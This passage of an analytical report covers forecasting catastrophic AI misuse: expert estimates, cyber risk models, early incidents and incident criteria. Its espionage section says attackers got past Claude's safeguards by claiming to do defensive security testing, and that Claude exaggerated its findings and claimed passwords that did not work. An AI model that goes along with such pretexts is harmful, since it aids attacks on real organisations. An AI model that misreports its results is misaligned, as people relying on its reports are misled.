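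Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study gave much more alarming results. Its experts estimated that, if organisations took no further measures against AI risks, 18 of 24 types of risk would each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

| Panel | Event | Period | Probability |
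|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, median specialist | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 0.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity, with rapid progress | By 2030 | 1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | 62% |
| Saeri and colleagues, average expert | Catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 21% |

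The 21% is hard to reconcile with the institute's panel, which gave at most a one-in-four chance by 2031 of any AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. This may be partly because Saeri and colleagues report arithmetic means, which a few very worried experts can raise, while the institute reports medians. Saeri and colleagues also define catastrophe more broadly in some ways. At the 2025 rate, online crime losses reported to the FBI would pass $100 billion in five years, so an expert who added up losses could count ordinary fraud and hacking as a catastrophe.

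Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have pictured different kinds of harm, and say the numbers summarise beliefs rather than measured frequencies. They also warn against combining the 18 risks. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more, but many overlap or would probably happen together.

### Expert estimates in models of cyber risk

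Experts may find it easier to judge one step of an attack than the total harm from all attacks. The non-profit SaferAI has therefore tried to break cyberattacks into steps, ask experts how AI would change each one, and calculate the total.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) is a pilot study of a single step of a cyberattack, in which criminals create malware and install it on a large company's systems. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve each one. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with an AI model that could solve that puzzle but none of the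 harder ones.

The estimates were 30–35% for the models of early 2025 and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. The experts had 15 minutes for each puzzle, and only seven of them answered every question. Murray and colleagues discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

A larger study followed. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors:

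expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The values without AI came from past incidents and expert review. To account for AI, a computer repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. The average is an arithmetic mean, so high estimates influence it heavily. In the human experts' results, a few very large losses pulled the average above the middle half of the outcomes.

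Murray and colleagues had difficulty finding enough experts. Nine of the 43 specialists they approached took part, and each had to give about 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts.

On the scenario that both people and Claude assessed, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, being 70% lower on two of them makes the total 91% lower. In some comparisons, the human experts' estimate of the added risk was more than ten times Claude's.

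In the models, AI raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in simple phishing. Expected losses fell in the other two, partly because Claude gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline and so left out some very large losses. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

Their method is also hard to apply to net-new harm, because the baseline is zero. If no amateur currently attacks uranium-processing plants, experts have no past counts of attackers or attempts to adjust.

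*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports more favourable results for simulated experts, whose estimates were accurate on three benchmarks and in three reproduced expert studies. If they are similarly accurate on AI risk, elicitation could become far cheaper and analysts could repeat it for every new model. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came from a specialist workshop, warns of circularity, because AI models would be judging the danger of systems like themselves.

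The workshop's participants were also concerned that most models of this kind treat the factors as independent. An AI model that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. If an attack has two steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 25% of the time if the steps are independent and 50% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. Experts can estimate such links too, and in an interview, *Building on Foundations*, Cooke credits nuclear safety work in the 1990s with developing ways to ask about them. However, the number of possible links grows quickly, from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten.

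Analysts can do some checks on a risk model without waiting for a catastrophe. They can vary each input to see whether the conclusion changes, or compare models with different structures. Two models may give different estimates of the yearly damage but the same answer about which safeguard would prevent the most, which may be all a developer needs to know.

### The case for and against relying on experts

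Nobody can score experts on a pandemic that hasn't happened. If one forecast puts the annual risk at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, a year without a pandemic would raise the odds in favour of the lower forecast by only about 1%.

Adding more experts may not make an estimate much more accurate, because they read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 46 experts is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. The small margin of error that a large panel reports doesn't include mistakes that all its members share.

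Other fields have accepted such weaknesses for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses elicitation to estimate the risks of power plants. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* reports that Cooke's method has also been used in aviation and climate research. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, scientists monitoring a volcano adopted a formal procedure after they had continued to disagree widely about what it would do next. *The Cooke Method*, published by Resources, summarises the view of Willy Aspinall, a specialist in volcanic risk, that pressing advisers to agree can backfire and that officials should get a measure of the uncertainty instead.

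The use of expert judgement in nuclear engineering and volcanology is only a partly reassuring precedent. Experts in those fields can learn from records of component failures and eruptions, which also provide seed questions for testing their judgement. Specialists in AI-assisted pandemics have much less evidence to draw on.

But a developer that doesn't formally consult experts still relies on somebody's judgement. Anthropic, for example, estimated that an uplift ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that estimate depended on assumptions about the baseline. If a company publishes such assumptions with their ranges, critics can say which one they dispute. Publishing only a single number without a range would hide the disagreement.

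### Forecasts that can be scored now

Experts' predictions can already be tested on events that would come before a catastrophe. Parry and colleagues did this by asking people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks in the Active Site laboratory trial.

| Group | Prediction without AI | Prediction with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
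| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Biosecurity experts' estimates fell between those of the other two groups. The people who knew most about the work were furthest from the result, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small, though, so the differences may partly be chance.

The forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory, whereas the panel in the 2025 study expected AI to take longer than it did to do well on a virology test. Assuming that experts always overstate the danger, or always understate it, therefore won't correct their forecasts.

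Accuracy on the trial was only modestly related to views about the larger risk. The 15 people who best predicted the trial's result gave a median estimate of 0.18% for a major outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimates of that risk, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The estimates also moved closer together, but participants had seen one another's forecasts by then, so conformity may partly explain the agreement.

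The same forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that reported cybercrime losses for 2026 would be $25 billion with slow AI progress and $31 billion with rapid progress. These predictions can be checked against the FBI's figure, which is due in spring 2027.

Such questions need careful wording. The panel gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. The controls didn't count as such a restriction because the model was already public.

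Organisers could use results like these as seed questions and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. They could ask what share of staff will click a link in the next phishing trial, or how often suppliers will refuse test orders for dangerous DNA. High scores would be a good reason to trust an expert on similar steps in a risk model, but a weaker reason to trust their estimate of how many people want to cause a pandemic, for which it is hard to think of any seed question.

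## What a first documented incident changes

A first recorded case of a harm gives forecasters something to check their estimates against. It proves that the harm can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it will. People may also disagree about whether AI was responsible, as they already have over a bombing in Las Vegas, an espionage campaign and a group of biological research projects.

### The Las Vegas bombing

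On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, and the truck exploded. Seven people nearby had minor injuries. Six days later, the police announced that he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said it was the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device.

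Investigators had the questions Livelsberger asked ChatGPT, so there was little doubt that he had used it, but it is much less clear that the answers mattered. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already publicly available online, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity. He also had years of military training, and a week after the explosion investigators still weren't sure what had set it off. He could probably have found the same information with a search engine, in which case ChatGPT saved him some effort but didn't increase the number of people hurt.

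People could also disagree about what kind of event it was. The FBI said it appeared to be a suicide by a decorated veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder, so a strict list of terrorist attacks might leave it out.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security company. They broke into only a few of their targets. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six decision points in each operation. It called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention.

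Several security researchers doubted how much of this was new. Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attack, such as internet addresses or malicious files, which other defenders could have used to check its account. He expected existing defences to work, because the hackers had relied mainly on ordinary open-source tools. Dan Tentler asked why attackers could get so much independent work out of models that often frustrated everyone else. Anthropic itself had reported that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The company also first said that the attack made thousands of requests a second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several a second.

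Even if the 80–90% estimate is right, it doesn't show how much harm AI added. If Claude did 85% of work that people would otherwise have done by hand, the same team could carry out nearly seven times as many attacks. But if Claude mostly replaced the automatic scanning programs that hackers have used for decades, the gain would be much smaller.

Later evidence supports the general claim better than the exact percentage. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and free software reproduced much of it. Britain's NCSC, which doesn't depend on Anthropic's records, reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents that autumn. Within a year, the disputed case had become one of many, so it mattered less whether the original account was exact.

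### Five cases of biological research

The biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report are harder to interpret because no known harm followed from them. Anthropic described five uses of Claude that could have supported biological weapons development. To its knowledge, no private company in any industry had published such evidence about its own platform before.

Two of the cases are the covert platform for life scientists and the bird flu researcher whom Anthropic's classifiers confined to weaker models. In the third, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application for research on the group of viruses that includes smallpox. The drafting took about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the classifiers didn't block the work. In the fourth, a researcher built a collection of animal toxins, mainly to look for painkillers and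 other medicines. In the fifth, a researcher who was redesigning toxins for a national research programme told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic established that these users, who were working scientists, had evaded its restrictions and that some had hidden what they were working on, but it did not establish why. The company wrote that "we do not assert that they intended harm". It withheld the names of their institutions and countries, partly because identifying the users could put them in danger. In the bird flu case, it judged that Claude had given only limited uplift, mostly through clerical help. In other cases, the help included real research assistance.

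The report also gives a rough denominator for its cases, which accounts of misuse rarely do. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it regards as adversarial and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five published cases alone would give a more alarming picture, because Anthropic chose them for being notable.

None of the five is a case of a novice making a pathogen, the standard example of a net-new harm. They are better evidence for the view of Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London. She told the Guardian the following month that well-resourced groups and states are the more immediate concern, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*).

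Anthropic learned more from the cases about which safeguards it needed than about how likely an attack was. Its classifiers hardly interfered with the two toxin projects, because the classifiers are meant to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic power. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users it had vetted.

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026), David Stiefel, who directs the organisation's biological policy work, welcomed the disclosure and advised readers to "neither dismiss these findings nor overreact to them". He thought the debate was no longer about whether anyone would try to misuse AI. That is true of the hackers and scammers elsewhere in Anthropic's report, but slightly too strong for the biologists, whose intentions are unknown.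 Stiefel was also reassured that Anthropic had disrupted each case, although the operator of the covert platform was back within days.

On 13 October, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service, MI5, said his greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). That hadn't happened, but MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, Constantin reports. McCallum announced a centre within MI5 to "separate the bluster from the realities", with experts from the NCSC, the National Crime Agency and the AI Security Institute. It is meant to give government departments a single assessment of such threats instead of competing ones.

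### What one event should do to an estimate

How much a first event should change someone's estimate depends on how confident they were in it. Suppose Ada and Ben both expect one AI-assisted pandemic per century. Ada is guessing, and thinks the frequency could easily be anywhere from one every 100,000 years to one every 20. Ben is more confident and puts it between about one every 300 years and one every 50.

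Statisticians often describe such beliefs with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters called the shape and the rate. The average of the distribution is the shape divided by the rate. Ada's belief has shape 0.5 and rate 50, and Ben's has shape 5 and rate 500, so both average 0.01 events a year. In effect, Ada is as sure as if she had watched for 50 years and seen half an event, while Ben is as sure as if he had watched for 500 years and seen five. If events are independent and occur at a steady average rate, the new estimate is:

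events per year = (shape + events seen) ÷ (rate + years watched)

| After four years | Ada's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No events | One per 108 years | One per 101 years |
| One event | One per 36 years | One per 84 years |
| Two events | One per 22 years | One per 72 years |

Observing one event instead of none would triple Ada's estimate and raise Ben's by a fifth. Both would have given such an event about a 4% chance within the four years, so it would surprise them equally, but Ada would learn more from it. When forecasters were surveyed about a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, the answers in the highest quarter were at least 200 times those in the lowest, so as a group the forecasters are much closer to Ada.

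Even Ada would learn little about frequency from the event. Her 95% range would still run from about one pandemic in 500 years to one in 12. She could rule out the very lowest rates she had considered, and anyone who had called such a pandemic impossible would be wrong. But a first case is too little evidence to tell reliably whether a harm will recur every decade or every two centuries.

Doubt about AI's role should weaken the effect. If Ada thinks there is only an even chance that AI made the pandemic possible, her estimate should be the average of the rates for one event and for none. That average is one event per 54 years, which is twice, rather than three times, what her estimate would have been without the event.

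Like the rule of three, the calculation assumes a steady rate, but a first event could change that rate. Other people might copy the attack, governments might tighten controls on materials, or developers might withdraw a model. If the attacker needed a very recent model, both Ada and Ben should give less weight to the years without an attack before that model's release and raise their estimates further.

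### When an incident counts as AI-enabled

The weakest test for calling an incident AI-enabled is whether somebody involved used AI. A stricter test is whether AI provided something the person used to cause the harm. The strictest is whether the harm would have happened without AI, and only this test measures what AI added.

| Case | Did the people involved use AI? | Known harm | Would it have happened without AI? |
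|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas bombing | Yes, according to the police | The attacker's death and seven minor injuries | Probably |
| Espionage campaign | Yes, according to Anthropic | A few successful break-ins | Perhaps, but more slowly or on a smaller scale |
| Biological research | Yes, according to Anthropic | None | The research itself probably would have |

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of criteria affects which AI incidents are judged to need an international response. They designed eight criteria and tried them on ten cases. The first is whether AI was a cause, and assessors state how confident they are in the answer. Five cases called for a full response, including the espionage campaign of November 2025, and two called for an alert. The framework excluded the other three.

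One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. Another was a school shooting by someone whose violent conversations OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged beforehand. Gomez and colleagues excluded it because they saw AI as a missed chance to detect the attack rather than a cause of it. Both decisions are defensible, but the ricin case shows the drawback of putting causation first. AI's role is often unknown early in an investigation, and a case that officials discard then may get no further attention.

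The same test can't be applied to some common harms. Gomez and colleagues point to OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. For any single conversation, nobody can say whether the user would have been well without it. The idea of a "first incident" is useful for a pandemic, but not for harms like this, which accumulate across many people and have no clear beginning. For these, Gomez and colleagues recommend watching for an abnormal change in the rate, as banks do with fraud losses.

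Under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, a catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. The Las Vegas bombing would fall far short of that threshold. Gomez and colleagues found that both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act usually require companies to report an incident only after harm has happened. In California, even the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Waiting for harm makes little sense when the harm is irreversible, because the report would arrive too late to prevent it.

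Public health officials have a better rule for such cases. The World Health Organization's regulations require countries to report a single case of smallpox, without waiting to see whether it spreads. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI. If a model helps somebody with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the incident would need an immediate response even if nobody had been hurt.

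### Incident trackers and near misses

Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 30 plots or attacks involving AI. That is enough to show that Las Vegas was not an isolated case and that would-be attackers use chatbots, as other people do. To estimate how much AI contributes, researchers would also need to know the total number of plots and what AI did in each.

As with AI-assisted cyberattacks, the count can rise as chatbots become more common, even if plots are no more frequent or deadly than before. The police may also find more cases simply because they have learned to search suspects' chat histories.

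A count of plots also misses much of the effect of propaganda, one of the main uses of AI that Byman and Subrahmanian expected in their CSIS brief. Someone who acts because of AI-written propaganda may never have used a chatbot. The AI Incident Database is broader because it includes alleged harms as well as proven ones. Its editors have developed labels for how certain a causal claim is, so researchers can exclude doubtful cases from an analysis while keeping them in the database.

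Trackers would be more useful for rare harms if they recorded near misses, meaning incidents that could have been disastrous but weren't. Aviation authorities investigate these without assigning blame, and banking rules treat them as information about risk. Gomez and colleagues found no binding rule that requires AI companies to report them. Usually only the company that builds a model can see a dangerous request, and it has the least incentive to report it.

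Near misses help because there are more of them. Suppose the police stop ten serious attempts to make a pathogen with AI in four years, or 2.5 a year. Ten cases would be enough to estimate the rate to within about a factor of two. If one attempt in 250 would otherwise succeed, the result is one attack per century, and if one in 25 would, it is one per decade. The chance of success would still be uncertain, but forecasters would no longer have to guess how many people try, which laboratory trials can't measure.

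But near misses have the same weakness as misuse reports, since a rise may only reflect better detection. The attempts that investigators discover are also likely to be the clumsy ones, so the success rate among the rest could be higher. People also have to agree on what counts as a near miss. The five biological cases would count if the definition includes any work that could help a weapon-maker, but not if it requires intent to harm.

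### The risk of overreaction

A first incident creates pressure to act at once, when investigators know least about who did it and how. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The letters came weeks after the attacks of 11 September and strongly influenced how President Bush and his advisers thought about terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory.

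Brobst, the defence analyst who wants developers to take conventional weapons more seriously, expects a similar reaction to AI. He warned in Breaking Defense (2026) that a major AI-assisted terrorist attack could lead to "unpredictable, heavy-handed regulations". He lists direct control of safety filters, compulsory data collection, export controls and limits on distributing models. He is trying to persuade companies that preventing such an attack is in their interest, so he has a reason to stress how much these rules would burden them.

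But a strong response isn't necessarily an overreaction. Suppose a pandemic would cost $1 trillion. On Ada's figures, one event raises the expected loss from about $9 billion a year to about $28 billion, so safeguards that cost $20 billion a year and prevented every such pandemic would become worth buying only after the event. On Ben's figures, the expected loss rises only from about $10 billion to $12 billion, so he should still reject them. Ada and Ben can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same attack justifies a new law.

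A first incident may also lead governments to prepare only for a repeat of it. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of judging future risks only by past experience the "Lucretius problem". They think analysts haven't thought of many of the worst risks from advanced AI, and they propose that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios and combine this with numerical estimates. If the first serious attack were chemical, for example, this exercise might stop governments from moving all their biologists to chemistry. But it would also add to the frightening stories that people object to when they think testing favours imagined catastrophes.

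Governments can reduce the pressure by deciding beforehand which measures they would take. Britain, for instance, has voluntary guidance asking suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders, and according to EconoTimes, the government has kept open the option of making it compulsory. Officials could decide now what evidence would justify that step. Waiting for an incident is riskier with open-weight models, whose release Tech Against Terrorism calls "potentially catastrophically irreversible" in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026). A law passed after the first attack could restrict later models but couldn't recall the one the attacker had used.

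### Nine predictions about the first major attack

One event is poor evidence of how often such attacks happen, but it can be good evidence of how they happen if people have said in advance what they expect. In October, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center. A pre-mortem is a planning exercise in which people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two invented scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

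A prediction is "falsifiable" if the facts of a real attack could prove it wrong. To see why that is valuable, suppose one analyst gives an 80% chance that the first attacker will use an open-weight model, and another gives 20%. If the attacker does use one, the odds that the first analyst has the better understanding rise fourfold. The same event would raise Ben's estimate of how often attacks happen by only a fifth. Predictions published beforehand also protect against hindsight, because almost any explanation can seem obvious once an attack has happened.

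The nine predictions aren't independent, though. If the attacker downloaded an open model, probably no developer noticed and no safeguard got in the way, so the three predictions about those facts would tend to succeed or fail together. People would also have to agree that an attack was major and that AI had enabled it. Otherwise, someone could excuse a failed prediction by saying that the real first attack was still to come. And if no attack happens for many years, nobody will be able to score the predictions in that time. Near misses could provide a check earlier and with less harm, if companies and police forces published enough about them.
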